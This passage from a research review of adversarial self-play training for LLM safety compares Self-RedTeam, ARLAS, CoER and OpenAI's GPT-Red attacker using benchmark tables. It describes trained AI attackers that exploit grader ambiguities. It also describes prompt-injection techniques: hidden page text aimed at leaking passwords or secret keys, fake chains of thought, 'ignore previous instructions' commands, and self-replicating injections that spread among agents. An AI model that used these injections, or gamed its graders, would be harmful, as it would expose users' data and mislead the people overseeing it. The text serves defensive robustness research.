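| 7B, untrained | 89.7% | 61.3% | 23.4% | 91.2% | 85.0% |
| 7B, Self-RedTeam | 72.6% | 42.3% | 15.6% | 88.8% | 81.8% |
| 7B, two adapters | 75.6% | 38.3% | 15.6% | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| 14B, untrained | 84.5% | 64.7% | 11.9% | 98.4% | 87.4% |
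| 14B, Self-RedTeam | 66.1% | 46.7% | 5.6% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| 14B, two adapters | 70.6% | 44.6% | 9.3% | 96.8% | 87.4% |

Two adapters were clearly better for the smallest model, which also kept nearly all its reasoning ability. For the larger models, neither method was consistently better.

The Self-RedTeam scores here are much worse than those in the latest Self-RedTeam paper, which reports WildJailbreak ASRs of 53.9%, 48.9% and 37.2% for the three sizes. La Malfa and colleagues may have tested an earlier release, and their untrained models also scored worse. Relative to each paper's own baseline, Self-RedTeam cut WildJailbreak ASR by 38% to 50%, while the adapters cut it by 16% to 24%.

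Even a clear win for the adapters wouldn't prove that separating the roles had caused it, because the two systems also differ in the number of weights they train, their learning rates, and their KL penalties. A run in which both roles shared one adapter would isolate the effect of separation, but the paper doesn't report one.

The attackers differed more. On 100 harmful goals, the adapter attackers succeeded against the original 3B and 7B models 35% and 24% of the time, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. Against Self-RedTeam's trained targets, the adapter attackers succeeded 17% and 18% of the time, while Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded against the adapter-trained targets 6% of the time at both sizes.

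Some of the 3B gap came from basic failures. The Self-RedTeam attacker sometimes gave advice on how to improve the prompt instead of writing an attack. The adapter attacks were also longer, averaging 233 tokens against 59 for the 3B models, though they weren't consistently more varied by embedding similarity. At 7B, the adapter attacker was much stronger than Self-RedTeam's, but the two targets were about equally robust, so a stronger attacker evidently doesn't guarantee a more robust target.

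### How large the gradient conflict is

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured the conflict directly in *Reflections and Fragments*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers and two of Self-RedTeam's developers. They had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B play both roles on 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests. For each conversation, they computed the update each role would make to the shared weights and the cosine of the angle between the two updates. A cosine of −1 means the updates are exactly opposed, and 0 means they are unrelated.

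On harmful requests, the cosine between the two updates averaged −0.00998, so they were almost perpendicular, at about 90.6 degrees. The conflict was systematic, since the cosine was negative in 66% of conversations, compared with 50% expected by chance. But adding the updates lost only 0.9% of their combined squared length.

The opposing rewards cause the conflict. When the researchers ignored the rewards and simply made each role's text more likely, the cosine became positive, at +0.059. When they paired the attacker's update from one conversation with the target's from another, the cosine was close to zero, at +0.00095. Real training adds up updates from many conversations, so it includes many of these mismatched pairs. If that small positive figure is accurate and the updates are of equal length, a batch of about a dozen conversations would have no net conflict.

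The result depends on how the rewards are assigned. Training gave credit message by message. With one reward at the end of the conversation instead, the cosine was −0.057, about six times as large but still an angle of only 93 degrees. The conflict was also stronger in some parts of the network, reaching a cosine of −0.034 in one type of layer.

These figures make it unlikely that conflicting updates seriously harm self-play at each step. They don't rule out harm that builds up slowly over hundreds of steps. Testing for that would require training a shared model and one with separate adapters under the same settings. Separate adapters prevent one role's update from overwriting the other's, because each role changes different weights.

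### What stays fixed and what still moves

Freezing the pretrained weights lets both roles use the original model as an exact reference for the KL penalty. Self-RedTeam also penalises distance from its starting model, but has to store a separate copy of it. In *Reflections and Fragments*, the adapters and their optimizer took up about 0.5 GB, compared with 72 GB for each copy of the Qwen model.

The anchor keeps the models close to the original only while the penalty is on. In the main Qwen and Gemma runs of *Reflections and Fragments*, $\beta$ was 0.03 for the first 40 steps and zero after that. Training a small adapter can also move behaviour far from the original. One of the rank-32 runs in *The Attacker in the Mirror* collapsed by step 100, after which the 7B target answered only 3.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

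When the base is frozen, the target still changes through its adapter, so this doesn't keep attacks close to realistic input the way freezing the whole target might. The attacker still affects the target through the prompts it writes.

Using separate adapters doesn't guarantee robustness either. The follow-up trained Qwen3.6 against attacks that split a harmful request into harmless-looking messages. With WildJailbreak's goals, the ASR of these attacks fell from 15.4% to 7.3%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. The ASR of Crescendo, a different attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, fell only from 28% to 27%.

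A developer has to freeze the target's adapter as well as the base to keep the target's behaviour fixed. Separate adapters make this easy and allow any of the schedules described earlier. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, alternate between two adapters of rank 64.

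## Populations of attackers and targets, up to production scale

Most of the language-model systems described so far pair one attacker with one target. The attacker can learn quirks specific to that target, and the target can learn to resist only the attacks its attacker currently writes. Training against a population of opponents can reduce both problems, but how much it helps and the resources it takes depend on where the opponents come from.

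### Kinds of population

A developer can train several attackers separately and draw one at random for each exchange, as Vinitsky and colleagues did with their simulated robots. This keeps the target from overfitting to any one attacker. Training each attacker separately takes more compute, and with a fixed amount of compute, each one gets less training. The attackers may also differ little, or even all converge on the same attack, if they start from the same language model and are trained on the same reward.

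Saving earlier versions of a single attacker takes fewer resources, since it only adds storage and the machines that run the old versions. These versions are meant to prevent forgetting by continuing to expose the target to tricks that the current attacker has dropped. But they all descend from one model, so they share any blind spot it has had from the beginning.

The developer must also decide how often to use each old version of the attacker. Suppose training lasts 15 iterations, and in each one the target's opponents are drawn uniformly from all versions up to and including the newest. The first five versions then supply 68% of the target's exchanges over the whole run, and the fifteenth supplies 0.4%. Much of the practice is therefore against early attackers, which are probably weak. AlphaStar's league reduced this problem by choosing past players more often if they still won.

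In the third arrangement, one attacker faces many targets, which is meant to keep the attacker from overfitting to one target or narrowing to one kind of attack. Write $R_j(x)$ for the success rate of attack $x$ against target $j$, with $m$ targets. An attacker that uses the same attack everywhere earns at most the left-hand side below, and one that chooses an attack for each target can earn the right-hand side:

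$$\max_x \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R_j(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_x R_j(x)$$

Suppose a forged notice from an administrator works 80% of the time on one target and 10% on another, and a fake error message does the reverse. Using either trick on both targets succeeds 45% of the time on average, while matching the trick to the target succeeds 80% of the time. If some other trick worked 80% of the time on both, the attacker could do just as well by using it alone. So matching helps only if the targets have different weaknesses and the attacker can tell which target it faces. The developer has to run all the targets, but doesn't have to train them if they stay frozen.

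### An early system with populations on both sides

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) keeps a growing collection of attackers and another of targets, to stop the attacks from narrowing to a few topics. In the paper's example, 54.7% of the questions from an attacker trained against a fixed target were about stealing and 23.1% were about killing. The method is a form of PSRO, which keeps every strategy it has found. In each iteration, a new attacker trains against frozen targets, and a new target trains against frozen attackers. The frozen models are drawn from the current equilibrium mix of their collection. Both new models then join the collections.

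Each conversation has three exchanges. The first attack comes from a human-written dataset, and the attacker writes the next two. A toxicity model scores the replies, and the attacker's reward is this score plus a bonus for differing from the other attackers. The target receives the negative of the attacker's reward, so it is not rewarded for helpfulness. In a separate test, targets trained on conversations of three to five exchanges kept more of their helpfulness than those trained on one or two.

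The researchers tracked exploitability, the total that the two sides could gain by switching to a best response:

$$\text{Expl}(\sigma) = \sum_{i} \Big(\max_{\sigma_i'} U_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - U_i(\sigma)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the pair of mixes, $U_i$ is side $i$'s payoff and $\sigma_{-i}$ is the opponent's mix. Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium. It fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. The 0.8 is an estimate because nobody can compute an exact best response to a language model, and a better attacker might reveal higher exploitability.

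The attack success rate (ASR) of the human-written openers fell from 52% to 1%. In the later exchanges, the newest attackers still succeeded about 10% of the time against the newest targets. Ma and colleagues also trained models against a single fixed opponent and then tested them against models from the populations. The table shows the average toxicity of the replies, and a score above zero means a reply is harmful.

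| Attacker | Target | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained against this attacker | −9.65 |
| From the population | Trained against the fixed attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against a fixed target | That fixed target | +10.02 |
| Trained against a fixed target | From the population | −6.90 |

Both models trained against a fixed opponent beat that opponent but lost to the other side's population, which is good evidence that they had overfitted. It is weaker evidence that keeping old opponents helps, because the populations also went through repeated rounds against new opponents. The comparison doesn't include ordinary alternation between one attacker and one target, which might have done as well.

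The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Keeping track of the models is manageable at that size, but 15 iterations from one starting pair produce 16 attackers and 16 targets, or 256 pairings. The method also ends with a mix of targets, but a developer usually wants to release one model. Later systems train a single target against a collection of attackers.

### ARLAS: one target against every earlier attacker

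*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARLAS, a system for agents that carry out tasks on web pages. The attacker adds a line of text to a page to try to make the agent reveal its user's private information, such as a password. The researchers wanted to prevent the cycling that occurs when a target forgets how to resist old attacks.

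For each of the target's training episodes, ARLAS therefore draws an attacker uniformly from all the versions so far. The current attacker trains only against the latest target, to keep it from relying on tricks that work only on outdated targets. An episode with an old attacker doesn't train the current one, so the system needs separate episodes for the attacker, whereas in ordinary co-training one episode can train both sides.

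The target earns +1 for completing its task and −1 for leaking information or failing the task. The attacker earns +1 for a leak and −1 otherwise. Both sides get −1 when the target fails its task without leaking anything, so the game is not strictly zero-sum, although the paper calls it that. The penalty for failing is useful because it keeps the target from gaining by doing nothing.

Wang and colleagues trained the system on BrowserGym, a set of simulated web tasks, and then tested it on AgentDojo, which has different tasks and attacks. The results for the open model Gemma3 12B are averages over three seeds:

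| Training | AgentDojo ASR | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| ARLAS with only the latest attacker | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| Attacks refined by search, attacker's weights frozen | 6.5% | 25.7% |
| SPAG, an earlier co-training method | 5.4% | 26.2% |
| Web tasks without attacks | 8.0% | 21.4% |

Without the old attackers, ARLAS was no safer than the original model. The researchers conclude that a population is critical for robustness that carries over to new attacks. SPAG's result counts against this, because SPAG also trains against only the latest attacker and did as well as ARLAS with the full population. But SPAG uses a different learning method, which may have mattered as much as the population. All the differences are small in absolute terms, since the original model already resisted nearly 94% of the attacks. On the second model, Qwen3 14B,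 the attack success rate fell only from 1.6% to 1.4%.

The evidence for using a population of attackers is stronger on unseen BrowserGym tasks. The ARLAS target had the lowest attack success rate against every method's attacker. Training it without the old attackers made it about as vulnerable as the target trained with the search method.

ARLAS's attacks also became more varied during training, as measured by embedding distance. But as with Active Attacks, the measure pools the attacks of all versions so far, so it doesn't show whether each version's own attacks stayed varied.

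### CoER: old opponents for both sides, then supervised training

In *CoER* (September 2026), Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker old opponents as well. Both sides start from the open model Qwen3.5-9B, and the target is an agent that uses tools for jobs such as banking and shopping. The attacker can insert text at several points in one task, and it sees how the agent reacted to its earlier attempts. The exchanges that contain attacks have the following mix:

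| Attacker | Target | Share | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | 40% | Both |
| Old | Current | 25% | Target |
| Current | Old | 25% | Attacker |
| Ready-made template | Current | 10% | Target |

Each side can keep up to four old versions. The system saves a candidate every 10 updates and may change which versions it keeps every 20. A new candidate first completes at least 32 scored exchanges in each of seven task areas. After that, a higher average reward makes it more likely to be kept. This rule favours strong opponents, which are not necessarily diverse.

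Training runs asynchronously on 56 GPUs. Sixteen update the two models, and the other 40 generate exchanges. Of those 40, 16 only run old versions as opponents, which takes more than a quarter of all the hardware. The system discards an exchange if the learner's text comes from weights more than one version old.

The table shows the target's results against a learned attacker from the same project. The attacker's weights were frozen, but it adapted its text within each task. The figures are averages over three tests of a single trained model.

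| Training | ASR | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Against fixed templates | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Co-training without old opponents | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Co-training with old opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by supervised training | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Fixed templates again produced most of the improvement that co-training achieved, and adding old opponents gave another two points. A separate comparison varied which side trained against old opponents. The ASR was 28.5% when neither side did, 28.0% when only the target did, as in ARLAS, 27.6% when only the attacker did, and 26.4% when both did. Each variant had one training run, and the highest and lowest results differ by 25 successful attacks out of 1,187, so chance could explain much of the difference.

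The attackers differed more. Each was tested against the original model, counting only tasks in which it had an opportunity to attack. The attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time when neither side had trained against old opponents, 58.2% when only the target had, 63.1% when only the attacker had, and 65.7% when both had. Practice against a variety of targets apparently made the attacker stronger, even though the target gained little from it at this stage.

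The last stage uses the attackers in another way. Zhang and colleagues had them attack two more capable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, while those models worked through the training tasks. They kept runs in which the model finished its task without obeying the attack. Together with some runs in which no attack had been triggered, this gave 5,760 demonstrations, and they fine-tuned the target to imitate them. To find out what co-training had contributed, they also fine-tuned the original model, and they made a second set of demonstrations under fixed attacks. The resulting ASRs were:

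| Starting point | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under learned attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Co-trained target | 9.0% | 0.25% |

The co-trained target and the learned attackers both helped. But the original model, without any reinforcement learning, reached 6.0% after imitating the stronger models under learned attacks, far below the 25.8% that co-training alone reached.

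The ASR is near zero partly because the target was trained against this family of attackers. When the researchers froze the final target and kept training an attacker from the same co-training run against it, the attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%. On another benchmark, AgentLAB, where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, the ASR was 37.4% for the original model, 15.8% after co-training and 14.1% after the supervised stage. Co-training therefore produced nearly all the reduction in successful attacks by this unrelated attacker. The supervised stage mainly helped the agent finish its work, raising safe completion from 70.4% to 77.1%.

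### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI has applied these ideas at a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. The attacker starts from GPT-5.5 and works mainly on prompt injections. A training iteration runs as follows:

1. Choose a task, a target and a harmful goal, such as making the target send a secret key to an outside address.
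2. Choose where the attack will go, usually in a single tool response such as an email or search result.
3. Let the attacker draft an attack, try it on the target through a query tool, and revise it. Discard these trial runs.
4. Check the final attack, and give the attacker no reward if it is invalid.
5. Insert a valid attack at the chosen place and let the target continue its task.
6. Score whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the target completed the task.
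7. Update the attacker and the target.

The query tool lets the attacker adapt within one iteration, before its weights change. The attacker can see what the target did with a draft, and often the probability the target assigned to each token. It can also write programs that test many variants at once.

The validity checks limit the attacker to what a realistic adversary could do. For instance, someone who controls a web page can change its text but not how the target's search tool works. Programs and language models check, for example, that an attack fits the format of the tool response or stays within a length limit. For jailbreaks, other checks reject conversations that no user would plausibly have. They also reject attacks in which the attacker supplies the forbidden material and only asks for a translation, since the reply would give the attacker no new information.

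In prompt-injection tasks, the target earns reward for ignoring the injected instruction and completing its original task. In jailbreak tasks, a rubric measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise that score and the target to lower it.

Flawed scoring remains a problem at this scale. In one example, the target's instructions forbid Unicode symbols, the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader records a failure. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities.

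### Learning attackers, frozen attackers and the number of targets

Before the main run, the researchers did smaller experiments in which a target had to keep following its developer's instructions despite conflicting messages. They trained targets against three kinds of attacker: a frozen language model instructed to attack, the same kind of model with the query tool, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The target trained through self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. The paper shows this in a graph but doesn't state the final scores.

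This agrees with most of the smaller studies. Like them, it doesn't separate the learning attacker's greater skill from its adaptation to the target, because neither frozen attacker had been trained with reinforcement learning.

The researchers also tested saved attackers against saved targets. Later attackers were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the target. In that experiment at least, the attacker didn't lose its ability to beat earlier targets as it adapted to later ones.

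They also tried training only the attacker, and report that these attackers did well mainly against the target they had trained on and were more likely to settle on a few strategies. The result is directly relevant to whether to freeze or update the target, and it fits the narrowing that Tava and Liu and colleagues measured against frozen targets. But it adds little evidence, because the paper marks it "not shown" and gives no numbers, number of runs or set-up details.

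In preliminary self-play runs with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks even though the target was also being updated. The researchers responded by adding more targets, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack.

In one such run, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen targets. The researchers then tried the attacks it had found for each target on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each target's own weaknesses. So an attacker can develop varied attacks against frozen targets, as long as the targets differ. The paper doesn't report a matching run with one frozen target or with nine updated ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

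### Whether the main run updated its targets

The paper describes the population in the main run in two ways. The abstract refers to "simultaneously-trained defender agents", and the algorithm as described updates both sides at every iteration. The section on the main run says that GPT-Red trained on "past defender models", up to and including GPT-5.5, but doesn't say whether those models kept learning.

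Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI started the targets from past models and then trained them further. The past models may instead have stayed frozen, as in the run with nine targets. In that case, the largest run of this kind trained one attacker against many frozen targets, and only the smaller experiments updated both sides. GPT-Red's success therefore doesn't show whether a frozen target or one that keeps training produces the better attacker.

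Early in training, GPT-Red wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it wrote fake chains of thought, which imitate the target's private reasoning so that the target treats the injected plan as its own. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks against GPT-5.1 than the human contestants had. It also manipulated an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office into cutting a price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

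### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, during reinforcement learning alongside its other tasks. The researchers estimated each attack's strength by trying it several times on a target. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing.

Seen from outside, this is training in rounds:

1. Train an attacker against the existing models.
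2. Use its attacks to train the next model.
3. Train a stronger attacker with the help of the new model.

Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in this way for each production model since GPT-5.2 and plans to continue. Each round produces a new model instead of updating the old one further, so OpenAI has to supply the attacks again for each generation.

The attacker's weights are also a generation behind, because GPT-Red learned from models up to GPT-5.5. Its query tool could make up for some of this delay if GPT-Red could test its drafts on GPT-5.6 during training. OpenAI says its attackers "generate attacks during model training", which would allow this, but neither the announcement nor the paper says which model GPT-Red queried or describes any updates to GPT-Red in response to GPT-5.6.

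GPT-5.6 did better than earlier models on every robustness test in the paper. In a repeat of the competition scenarios, GPT-Red could query each model and revise its attacks, but its attack success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks that used fake chains of thought, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in the harder tests, which used strong attacks, datasets and task areas held out from training. It also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error, but the contestants had written those attacks against older models.

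The Hacker News (2026) also reports OpenAI's figure of six times fewer failures than GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections, where the attack is in the user's own message. The paper lists over-refusal among OpenAI's measurements but gives no results for it.

### Why comparing model generations does not isolate the schedule

GPT-5.1 had substantial robustness training but never trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker. The gap between it and GPT-5.6 therefore includes the effect of training on such attacks at all, along with everything else OpenAI changed over several generations. A more capable model may also be better at recognising that an instruction in a search result didn't come from its user.

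GPT-5.5 is a closer comparison because it had trained on attacks from an earlier version of GPT-Red. Both models went through the same kind of round, so the difference between them could come from a stronger attacker, more varied tasks, more training on attacks or a better starting model. The comparison can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had updated the attacker during GPT-5.6's training.

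The choice of test attacker may also exaggerate the gain. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5 but not against GPT-5.6, and it might have found more weaknesses in GPT-5.6 after the same amount of training against it. Part of the fall in ASR between the two models could therefore be due to the attacker being less familiar with GPT-5.6. The fake chain-of-thought test has a related limit, since its attacks came from an OpenAI attacker that specialised in them, and GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same programme.

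To isolate the effect of the update schedule, OpenAI would have to train copies of one model on equal numbers of attacks, one against a frozen GPT-Red and another against a GPT-Red that kept learning from that copy. It would then have to test each finished copy against new attackers trained separately against that copy.

### Production practice beyond GPT-Red

OpenAI used learned attackers on a product before it published GPT-Red. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find exploits in the company's browser agent, so that developers can patch them before criminals use them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also reports using more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on an automatic search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. That is about a month of continuous work for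 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The search continues to test the model's safeguards after release, so it can find failures that appear only once training is over.

OpenAI disclosed in September that its attacker, GPT-Red, had found prompt injections that spread like a computer worm (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In simulations, agents that read one copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could pick it up. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans another round of training against such attacks for future models.

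Other laboratories also train their models on attacks. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of adversarial reinforcement learning, in which they include attacks from people, from language models instructed to attack, and from real use. Google's work on defending Gemini used automated search to refine prompt injections. Wang and colleagues object that such searches still depend on starting attacks and mutation rules that people write. Most of them worked at Google, but they tested their alternative, ARLAS, only on open models and not on Gemini.
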